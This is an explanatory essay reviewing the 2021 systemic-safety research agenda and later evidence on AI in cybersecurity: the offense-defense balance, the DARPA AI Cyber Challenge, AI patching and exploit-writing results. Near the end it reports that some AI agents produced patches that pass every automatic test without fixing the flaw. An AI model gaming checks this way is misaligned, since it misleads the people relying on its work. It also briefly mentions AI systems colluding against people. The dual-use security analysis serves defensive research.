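# The systemic safety goals of 2021: AI for cyberdefense, forecasting, decision support and cooperation, assessed in 2026

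## What the 2021 agenda asked for

Systemic safety research uses machine learning to reduce hazards in the setting where people build and use AI systems, including the software the systems depend on and the institutions whose leaders decide what the systems are for. Most AI safety research studies the systems themselves, such as how they fail under strange conditions or what goals they end up pursuing. Machine learning, the basis of nearly all current AI, is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

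The term "systemic safety" goes back to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda published in September 2021 by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. It listed problems that they considered ready for researchers to work on, sorted into four areas. Robustness is about withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring is about spotting hazards, including misuse and abilities that a system's makers did not know it had. Alignment is about building systems that pursue human values, which are hard to write down. The fourth area was first called external safety and later renamed systemic safety.

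"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" explains its division of safety research in a footnote, using the example of a wet floor. It treats risk as the product of three things: how common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how much harm it does. Monitoring reduces exposure, as a warning sign does for people who heed it. Robustness reduces harm, in the way that young adults are hurt less than the elderly when they slip. Systemic safety reduces the hazard itself, as a fan does by drying the floor. Alignment, which aims to keep AI systems from creating hazards of their own, has no counterpart in the example.

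Hendrycks and colleagues argued for the systemic safety goals on the grounds that AI systems fail more easily, and people misdirect them more easily, when their surroundings are insecure or turbulent. An intruder who gets in through ordinary software can take control of an AI system even if its own goals were fine. Political turbulence creates a similar risk. Nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, they noted, yet misunderstanding and political tension led to several close calls during the Cold War. They expected institutions to direct the most powerful future AI systems, so they wanted tools that would help those institutions make good decisions. They also acknowledged that technical fixes have limits and that safe deployment would require policy work too.

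The authors wrote for machine learning researchers in general, which affected their wording. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks explained that they had kept existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) implicit to avoid putting readers off, and had sometimes used the phrase "permanent catastrophe" instead. He was blunter in these comments, saying that software flaws could let powerful models spread to people who should not have them, and that he thought this might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons.

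### Some security vocabulary

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. For example, a program for opening images might not properly check the files it receives, so a specially made image can cause it to run a stranger's instructions. That image is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Once the developers learn of the mistake, they can release a patch, a change to the software that removes the mistake, but it protects only those who install it.

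A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is available, so called because the developers have had zero days to fix it. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch, that remains wherever nobody has installed the patch. A hospital that updates its computers twice a year can be open to the same n-day for months. Finding flaws, writing patches and getting people to install them are separate jobs, so a tool that speeds up one may not help with the others.

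An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. For example, a chatbot acts as an agent when it searches code for a flaw, runs the program and tries out a repair by itself, but not when it only explains the flaw. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) anticipated such agents in broad terms. It said that neural networks were rapidly gaining the ability to write code and interact with the outside environment, and that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity.

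### Cybersecurity: four predictions and five requests

The predictions all carry a "may" or a "could". Stated one at a time, they are:

1. The skill needed to hack may fall sharply. Hacking took specialized skills in 2021, and the authors thought this could change if people were able to fine-tune leading models for it, that is, train them further on that task.
2. Machine learning may make automated attacks stronger, faster, stealthier and more likely to succeed, and may let attackers carry out more of them.
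3. Attackers may gain the upper hand. Security aims to make attacks costly, and the balance tips if attackers get a larger menu of options that take negligible effort.
4. Offense and defense may become less interchangeable than they have been.

Attackers and defenders have traditionally used much the same knowledge, so someone who studies how to break into systems also learns how to protect them. If that overlap shrinks, research on attacks helps defenders less, and working directly on defense makes more sense. The 2021 agenda gave this as its reason for preferring defensive research.

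The prediction about skill is the easiest to test, because one can look for people with little training who carry out attacks that used to need experts. "The upper hand" is harder to test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no date or measure, and the total damage from attacks could grow simply because there is more software to attack. They supported it mostly by analogy with attacks on machine learning systems, where a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a program mislabel it and where defenses were struggling to keep up. Whether ordinary software behaves the same way is a question for the theory of offense and defense. Hendrycks and colleagues also called the severity of the risk speculative.

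They then asked researchers for the following:

5. Tools that detect intruders and impersonators, and that notice when a program is sending packets (small units of network data) when it should not.
6. Tools that analyze code and find vulnerabilities, and that model binaries, meaning programs in the form a computer runs, so as to detect malicious content that someone has disguised.
7. Tools that predict the future phases of an attack.
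8. Tools that apply patches and make code more secure, so that they fix the flaws they flag.
9. A focus throughout on techniques that are "clearly defensive".

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposed metrics only for warnings about future phases of an attack: lead time, precision, recall and the quality of the explanation that comes with each warning. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm. A tool needs both, because one that raises an alarm at everything has perfect recall but too little precision to be useful. The paper's section on monitoring adds that too many false alarms from any detector wear out the people who have to respond to them.

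Asking for tools that find vulnerabilities is in some tension with asking for clearly defensive work, because attackers can use the same tools. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a follow-up post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew the line a little more sharply. It asked for methods that people could not easily turn to attack, "such as detectors and not automated pentesters". (A pentester, or penetration tester, breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points.) But it also listed research on finding and patching flaws at scale as existing work in the area, so Woodside and Hendrycks evidently counted flaw-finding as defensive when it is paired with repair. They also recorded the criticism that the whole area might do harm unless funders strongly discouraged work on new attack capabilities.

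### Decision making

The second half of the agenda's text on systemic safety is about political leaders and military command centers, and the authors themselves called it "speculative". It contains two requests, a warning and a hope:

10. Forecasting tools. Machine learning systems could take in more information than people, work faster, be nonpartisan and consider several perspectives, and so make more accurate predictions. To test them, researchers could have a system predict pivotal historical events with access only to data from before those events.
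11. Advisory systems that raise crucial considerations, meaning facts or arguments that would change a decision if the decision maker knew of them.
12. People may rely too much on an accurate forecasting tool, and the way it presents its data may encourage them to take risks.
13. Together, such tools could reduce the chance of rash decisions and inadvertent escalation.

Forecasting here means giving probabilities for events in the next few months or years, such as a conflict or an epidemic. Forecasters' scores depend on accuracy and calibration. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain.

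The advisory systems would help find questions to ask, whereas forecasting answers questions that someone has already asked. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined a system that brings up similar past situations and base rates (how often a kind of event happens in general), and that could eventually identify stakeholders, suggest options and point out trade-offs. They proposed no test for this comparable to the one for forecasting. It is hard to think of a good one, because historians will agree less often on which consideration would have changed a president's mind than on whether a war broke out.

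Over-reliance means following a tool's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. The warning concerns tools that work, because people have good reason to stop checking a tool that is usually right. Over-reliance could therefore become a bigger problem as accuracy improves. The hope of fewer rash decisions also depends on whether leaders listen, since a system could win every forecasting contest without changing any decisions.

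By June 2022, both the aims and the doubts about them had grown. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that AI systems might become superhuman at forecasting geopolitical events and might point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking in moments like the Cuban Missile Crisis. They considered this fairly far beyond what the models of the time could do. They also called the area tentative, because a better forecaster might simply be a more capable AI in general, and they did not want safety research to speed up general capabilities. The criticisms they listed included the writer Nassim Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare disasters.

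### Cooperation

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) has one sentence on cooperation. After explaining that its list is not exhaustive, the paper says that "using ML to help facilitate cooperation may emerge as a research area" and cites an earlier paper on cooperative AI. It gives cooperation no section, research directions or rating. The preceding sentence suggests tools to help regulators audit the AI industry in much the same way.

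The 2022 post made cooperation a full third area, alongside cyberdefense and decision making. Hendrycks, who wrote it with Woodside, was the only one of the four original authors involved, so the change can't be taken as the view of all four. The subject also shifted from using machine learning to help any parties cooperate, as in the 2021 sentence. Woodside and Hendrycks were mainly concerned with AI systems that have to cooperate with people and with each other, the subject of a research program that relies heavily on games and simulations.

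The 2021 agenda anticipated a future with many AI systems serving different people. Even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners could all end up worse off, as happens when everyone overfishes the same lake. The agenda also suggested that cooperating systems might together restrain one that was seeking power, provided the group was more powerful. It addressed the objection that systems which are good at cooperating may also be good at colluding against people. It proposed looking for traits that help with cooperation but do little for collusion, such as a disposition to help strangers, since collusion depends on a closed group.

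### How the authors rated the areas

Version 3 of the 2021 paper has an appendix that rates twelve problems from 1 to 3 on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The scores had fairly specific meanings:

| Score | Importance: what progress would do | Neglectedness: research so far | Tractability: what to expect from more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce risks of catastrophes | Among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | A large effort would probably not be very fruitful yet |
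| 2 | Directly reduce risks from potential permanent catastrophes | Some attention at leading conferences, or neighboring problems get plenty | Reliable, continual progress |
| 3 | Directly reduce risks from more plausible permanent catastrophes | Few related papers at leading conferences | A large effort would be highly fruitful, with obvious easy gains |

Cybersecurity scored 2 for importance and 3, the top score, for both neglectedness and tractability. No other problem on the list scored 3 on both. Informed decision making scored 2 on all three measures. Hendrycks and colleagues called the ratings a rough sketch and meant them to show where one more researcher could do the most good. The ratings are still useful as a record of what the group expected in 2021, which was easy gains in defensive security for anyone who put in the work and steadier progress in forecasting.

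In their 2022 post, Woodside and Hendrycks left cyberdefense at 2 for importance, 3 for neglectedness and 3 for tractability. Its importance was only a 2 because reckless groups that fail to steal a powerful AI system might build one themselves. They raised the neglectedness of decision making to 3, arguing that few people cared about skilled forecasting and even fewer about machine learning for it. Cooperation scored 3, 3 and 1. They thought it was the part of systemic safety most directly aimed at existential risk, and also the hardest to make progress on, because research on several AI systems making long series of decisions together was so difficult at the time.

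### What changed between versions

The most visible change is the name, from "external safety" throughout version 3 to "systemic safety" in the same places in a later text. The definition changed too. In the wet-floor footnote, external safety reduces "hazards encountered in deployment", while in the later text systemic safety reduces "systemic hazards". A 2022 abstract by Hendrycks and his coauthors goes further by distinguishing the "inherent model hazards" that alignment deals with from the "systemic hazards" around the model.

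Hendrycks and colleagues also made a smaller change to one of the requests. In version 3 they wrote that machine learning could help analyze code, detect vulnerabilities and "generate unexpected inputs to programs". The last technique, called fuzzing, involves feeding a program many odd inputs and watching for crashes, which often point to a flaw. In the later text they kept code analysis and vulnerability detection but removed the clause about unexpected inputs. They also removed three references, two on fuzzing with neural networks and one on using neural networks to trace how data moves through a program. They did not explain the cut in either text. Fuzzing is useful to attackers as well as defenders, but so is the vulnerability detection that they kept.

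## Arguments about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The 2021 agenda said that attackers might gain the advantage in cybersecurity but gave no way to measure this. Researchers usually discuss the question in terms of the "offense-defense balance", which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending, at a given level of technology and spending. The idea comes from the study of war. If an invader has to spend $3 million on its army to beat a country that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3 to 1.

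The term gets vaguer when people apply it to computers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects nine arguments for each side. It also lists several things that people mean by the balance, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how much effort they take. These can move in different directions, and break-ins could become more common at small firms but rarer at banks. According to the report, an overall verdict is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push the balance toward defense wherever it stands now. That is reasonable advice for governments, but Hendrycks and colleagues based their research advice partly on a prediction about the balance, so the reasons behind the prediction matter.

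### One way in, many chances to get caught

The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to close all of them. It has three premises: large programs contain many flaws, defenders can't find every one, and any one is enough to do serious harm. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, where they say that a single missed threat can compromise an entire defense.

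Defenders probably can't find every flaw. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether any path through the code leads to an exploitable state, and better AI does not remove this limit. However, the limit applies only to methods that must work on all programs. Engineers have proved security properties of particular ones, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. That took tens of person-years, and AI may make such proofs less work.

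The premise that one flaw is enough is weaker. A flaw in a web server usually gets an intruder only as far as the server. They still have to explore the network, gain more permissions, reach the data and get it out, and the defender may notice them at any point. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each carries an independent 10% risk of detection, the intruder gets through unnoticed only about 35% of the time. Security engineers call layering protections like this "defense in depth".

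In an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Andrew Lohn of CSET warned that AI threatens defense in depth, which may fail against attackers who adapt and work at large scale. An attacker who tries the same ten steps on a thousand networks would complete them all on about 350, and on more if they learned from early failures how to avoid detection.

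### Who can afford unreliable tools

Guo and colleagues argue that attackers can tolerate current AI's mistakes more easily than defenders can. A criminal whose tool fails 49 times out of 50 can move on to other victims. A defender may interrupt legitimate work because of a false alarm, or break a system by installing a faulty AI-written patch. Defenders therefore need extra checks, usually by people, which use up some of the time that AI saves.

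The counterargument is that failed attacks give the attacker away. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used simple mathematical models to study several kinds of attack, including phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. They expected AI to cause only a limited increase in phishing intrusions, because attackers may hold back to avoid detection. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* goes further and argues that defense likely has more to gain from automation than offense.

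Both sides seem partly right, but about different kinds of attackers. An attacker who wants money from any victim can tolerate many failures, but a spy agency that wants to stay inside one ministry's network for a year can't.

### Who learns of a flaw first

Developers can examine their code before anyone else sees it. If AI finds flaws quickly, they can fix more of them before release, so attackers never get to use them. Lohn and Jackson found that this advantage depends on how the tools improve. Tools that find the same flaws faster favor defenders, but tools that keep finding new flaws for longer, as human experts do with products already in use, may favor attackers because they add to the flaws that attackers can use and defenders have to repair.

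Defenders also benefit from access to the source code, but many programs are open source, so attackers can read it too. Guo and colleagues also expect AI to get better at working out what a program does from its compiled code, which would erode defenders' advantage with closed software.

A released patch can help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy fixes. It isn't clear that keeping flaws secret would help. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts an argument by the legal scholar Swire that openness about software helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and news of them prompts programmers to change the code. An army, by contrast, would learn little from outsiders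 by publishing the location of its land mines. Swire's argument depends on the changed code reaching users.

### What happens as both sides invest more

Defenders have another possible advantage, which is that a program contains a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what follows if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding them. In their basic model, a program has N flaws, the attacker's effort A is enough to find A of them, and the defender's effort D is enough to find D of them. The searches are independent, and any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is then:

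min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and the two sides make equal efforts to find them. If each finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has about 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

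Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Half a wall is less than half as good as a whole one because an invader can go around it, as Germany did in 1940 when it attacked France where the Maginot Line did not reach. The pattern does not hold for every kind of conflict. If an attacker fires more missiles at a ship and the ship fires more interceptors, more missiles will probably hit the ship, since each interceptor may miss and the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them.

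In the model, better AI tools have the same effect as more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought that automated flaw-finding would, other things being equal, help attackers at first. Automation would clearly favor defenders if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches remove few of the flaws attackers would use. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this holds while both sides find few flaws, but not when defenders find nearly all of them. They added that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws more often, which would help defenders. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this some support by arguing that severe flaws are often easy to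 spot. Guo and colleagues suggest that randomness in AI output could instead lead the two sides to different flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the result matters only if companies invest in defense.

### A worked example with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula has no term for whether anyone installs the fixes. Suppose a company uses software with 100 flaws, and an attacker finds 10 of them. Defenders, meaning the developers and anyone who reports flaws to them, find 90. If the searches are independent, about 9 of the attacker's 10 flaws are among those that defenders found. If the company installs every fix, 1 flaw stays open to the attacker. If it installs only half of the fixes, another 4.5 stay open on average, for a total of 5.5. In general, the number is:

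10 × (1 − share of flaws found × share of fixes installed)

Better searching helps this company only slightly. Raising discovery from 90% to 99% lowers the number from 5.5 to about 5, whereas raising installation from 50% to 90% lowers it to 1.9.

The example so far assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the patches. Suppose instead that the attacker can also exploit a fifth of the published flaws they had not found themselves. The company that installs half of the fixes has 45 published flaws open. The attacker already knew about 4.5 of these and learns to exploit 8.1 more. Including the 1 flaw that defenders missed, the attacker can exploit 13.6 flaws at that company.

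| Flaws that defenders find | Fixes that the company installs | Flaws open to the attacker | The same, if the attacker learns from patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | All | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| 99% | 50% | About 5 | 14 |

The company that installs half of the fixes is now worse off than if no defender had looked for flaws, and finding more flaws makes it slightly worse off still. This happens whenever the attacker can exploit more than about a ninth of the flaws revealed by patches. A company that installs every fix still gets the full benefit. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, recommends identifying especially vulnerable targets instead of giving a net verdict on offense and defense. The example supports this approach, because the effect of finding flaws depends on how many fixes a company installs.

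The example assumes that all flaws are equally harmful and equally easy to find, that patches work, that the company picks patches at random and that nobody adds new flaws. It also leaves out the benefit of installing the remaining patches later. The assumption that the attacker and defenders find flaws independently matters a lot when the company installs every patch. The 1 open flaw becomes 0 if defenders find everything the attacker finds, and 10 if the attacker finds exactly the flaws that defenders missed. If the company installs only half of the patches, 5 flaws stay open even when defenders find everything the attacker finds.

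Installing only some of the fixes also removes the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If the company installs half of them and both sides search equally hard, the number of open flaws keeps rising as both sides find more, even if attackers learn nothing from patches. It goes from 9.5 when each side finds 10% of the flaws to 37.5 at 50% and 50 at 100%.

Lohn and Jackson also modeled the race between patching and exploitation. They found that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. According to CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a one-page summary of the work, instant exploits and instant patches together would leave 30% more systems exposed after a hundred days than if neither existed. If people installed patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities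 would fall by about 25%. The summary also gives a "400 percent" decrease in exposed computers after a hundred days, which is impossible as written and presumably means that the number would be four or five times smaller.

### The case for expecting attackers to gain first

Guo and colleagues tried to estimate AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what attackers could already do. They graded the evidence of AI's effect on each step of an attack and of a defense, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. They found large-scale effects on fraud and other attacks on people, and on the final stage of attacks, in which intruders steal data or do damage. They rated AI as having no demonstrated effect on the development and installation of fixes, although they mentioned research on AI-written patches and at least one patch for a real program.

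They concluded that attackers would probably gain more in the short term, partly because a sudden advance in AI can reveal many software flaws at once while installing fixes remains slow. They expected the balance to shift later if defenders got early access to new models, removed flaws systematically and built more software with proven security properties.

Some of their evidence is already out of date. In April 2025 they reported that leading models rarely solved expert-level hacking challenges. A year later, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The argument about installation does not depend on those scores, and it becomes more pressing as models find flaws faster.

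### Should defenders build AI that can attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers in 2021 to stay with "clearly defensive" techniques. This advice is supported by the fact that attackers can take over many security tools. Guo and colleagues list examples at almost every stage of defense. Tools that test a system by breaking into it can guide real break-ins, and an agent that installs patches automatically could install malicious software instead. But the advice is hard to follow, because even repair tools, which the 2021 agenda specifically requested, have offensive uses.

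Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue for nearly the opposite policy. They write that a shortage of skilled labor has protected most organizations until now, because tailored attacks were worth the expense only against valuable targets. AI agents remove this protection by making each attempt cheap. Refusals and filters built into AI models won't keep such agents from attackers, who can run and retrain their own copies of openly available models. Defenders therefore need their own agents to predict which flaws attackers will use. Wenbo Guo, a lead author of the 2025 analysis that lists the offensive uses of defensive tools, is also an author of this paper.

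In the worked example, the company that installs half of the patches installs 45. If it knew which 9 of the published flaws the attacker had found, it could patch those first and have only 1 flaw open, as if it had installed every patch. No real prediction will be that good, but even a moderately good one would help an organization that can't install every patch promptly.

Zhuo and colleagues propose three safeguards: releasing attack-capable agents in stages according to their measured abilities, confining them to isolated and closely monitored test networks, and using the agents' findings to train separate agents that only defend. This proposal is in some tension with their argument that restricting access to AI models fails in the long run because models leak or other people replicate them. An attack-capable agent could leak as well. They acknowledge that keeping such abilities in responsible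 hands is a significant challenge.

The disagreement is about whether research adds much to what attackers will have anyway. Claude Mythos Preview is evidence against relying on restraint by security researchers alone. Mosk reports that Anthropic did not train it to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Avoiding offensive research would not have prevented this, but it would still limit ready-made attack tools. The 2021 advice therefore holds up better as a rule about what to release than about what to study.

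### The International AI Safety Report and the limits of theory

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, described it as uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. It said the answer would depend partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. For example, critical industries have no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which slows defenders but not attackers. The report also warned governments that broad restrictions on offensive uses could hold back defense. It was published in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

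Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how often the two sides find the same flaws, how many fixes people install, how often attackers learn from patches and how quickly programmers add new flaws. Theory can't supply these numbers. Some data come from Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds compared with Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change.

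These results count against the fear that disclosing more flaws quickly gives attackers more exploits. They are weaker evidence that the program took flaws away from attackers, because the share fell as the total grew. Defenders may have found flaws that attackers would have found later, or flaws that nobody would have used, which would be consistent with Rescorla's argument. The data also show when vendors fixed their software, but not whether users installed the fixes.

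## Contests and laboratory tests of AI that finds and fixes software flaws

In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues asked for tools that would fix the flaws they found. At the time, AI models that wrote code were better known for adding flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early tool for completing code, 89 programming tasks chosen because security mistakes are easy to make in them. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, though the share for everyday code was probably lower.

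*Are LLM Patches Secure* compares developers' own changes with those of Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, on over 20,000 issues from real software projects, mostly ordinary bug reports. Llama introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. The model is well behind those of 2026, and in this comparison it worked without the tools that let an agent run its code and correct mistakes. A current agent may do much better, but every repair is new code and can introduce new flaws.

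### How a cyber reasoning system works

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, confirms and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of seven such systems, all finalists in a contest that the US defense research agency DARPA held in 2025. The designs differ a lot, but the work goes roughly like this:

1. Search for flaws. All seven systems used fuzzing to make the programs crash. Language models helped by writing short scripts that produce inputs in the right format. Most systems also had models read the code and list suspicious places.
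2. Prove that the flaw is real. The system has to produce an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave. Until then, a suspicious piece of code may be a false alarm.
3. Write a patch. An agent reads the crash report, looks through the code for the cause and changes it.
4. Test the patch. The system rebuilds the program, tries the crashing input again and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

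Suppose a program reads a caption's length from a file, then copies that many characters into a space that holds 100. A fuzzer tries a file that gives the length as 5,000, and the program crashes. The agent adds a check that rejects captions over 100 characters. The file no longer crashes the program and ordinary captions still work, so the patch passes.

Two of the finalists also fuzzed the program again after patching it, and three used a language model to judge the patch. Three finalists sometimes submitted a patch without proof of the flaw, which is riskier but helps with flaws that are easy to see and hard to trigger.

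### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The contest organizers added flaws to copies of real open-source programs. They modeled most of these on past flaws but wrote them by hand, so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training. In the semifinal of August 2024, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real bug in the database program SQLite3. Seven teams advanced to the final and received $2 million each.

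The final, in August 2025, ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

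Published accounts give two sets of percentages for the planted flaws:

| | Semifinal | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the program manager, Carney, gave the total number of planted flaws as 70. The organizers later reviewed the count and revised it to 63, which raised the percentages without changing what the systems had done. The teams patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of those they found, but DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws they found.

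Better AI surely explains some of the rise from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final, but so do the different rules and the extra year of engineering. The two rounds also tested the systems on different programs, and the semifinal confined them to a restrictive computing environment. The semifinal accepted patches only for flaws that the same system had proved, which held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them.

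The cost of about $152 in Carney's slides is for each scored success, which could be not only a patch but also a proof of a flaw, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a correct grouping of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure is high partly because several teams often fixed the same flaw. A company running one system would pay for less duplication but would probably also find fewer flaws than all seven did together.

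### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 393 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belong to Team Atlanta, attribute the result mainly to stability and accuracy. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems stopped working after the third and fourth of seven phases. Another system produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Theori would have come second without a penalty for incorrect submissions.

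To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried basic tools on them under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two simple AI agents, which received the crashing inputs and so did not have to search for the flaws, correctly patched 31 and 33. The researchers concluded that a system that only applied such basic methods reliably would have placed in the top three.

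Language models did help find more flaws. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, often because triggering the flaw required input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, that random changes would almost never produce. But in 15 of the 22 cases, the systems were examining a recent change to the code, so they knew roughly where to look.

This partly supports the 2021 prediction of easy gains in cybersecurity. Much of the gain in this contest came from running known techniques reliably at scale.

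### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues reviewed by hand the patches that had passed all automatic checks. They judged 38% of those from one simple agent and 46% of those from the other to be wrong. Some agents stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing its cause. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but missed another. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but miscolored pixels at the edge of the picture.

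The contest systems had the same problem. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. Only 32% of Theori's were, and most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks. Shellphish, the team that fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, got every patch right, although it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of models and agent software available in February 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The best fixed about 45, roughly as many as all seven contest systems combined, though the contest systems had to find the flaws first. An agent from 2025 fixed 33. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% of the best agents' and about 40% of the weakest agent's were still wrong. Having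 a model choose among patches from three different agents helped somewhat, apparently because a bad patch is easier to recognize next to a good one.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much worse results. The company, which makes a password manager, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write patches for six recently disclosed flaws. It expected a success rate above 67%. Of 6,080 patches, 26% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20% fixed it but changed something else about the program, for example by making it reject valid inputs. The other 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

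1Password made the task hard by choosing flaws that had to be fixed in several places and by including wrong information about the cause or the fix in some prompts, as real bug reports sometimes do. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with correct information and fell to 15% with wrong information, so wrong information explains only a small part of the failure rate. The difficulty of the flaws probably explains more, since results varied widely among the six. The company also used default settings and limited spending, which it acknowledges may have worsened the agents' results.

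More thorough checking can catch some patches that only hide a crash. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a set of repair tasks for AI agents, fuzzes the patched program further and uses differential testing, which compares the program's behavior with that of a version correctly fixed by a human. This comparison isn't possible for a newly discovered flaw, because no human fix exists yet.

### Progress on exploits

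Exploits are easier to check than patches. An agent trying to take control of a program can see whether it has succeeded and, if not, try again. No comparable test shows that a patch has closed every route to a flaw and broken nothing. The ease of checking exploits may be one reason models' ability to write them improved so suddenly in 2026.

Anthropic had its Opus 4.6 model try to exploit flaws the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which had since been patched. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic wrote that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, the company repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

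Other developers had models that were nearly as capable. Willison (2026) quotes a September report in which Anthropic compared several models on 100 harder exploitation tasks. Mythos Preview took full control of the target program in 6% of trials, and GLM-5.3, an openly available model, did so in 4%. Opus 4.6 and the previous version of GLM never succeeded.

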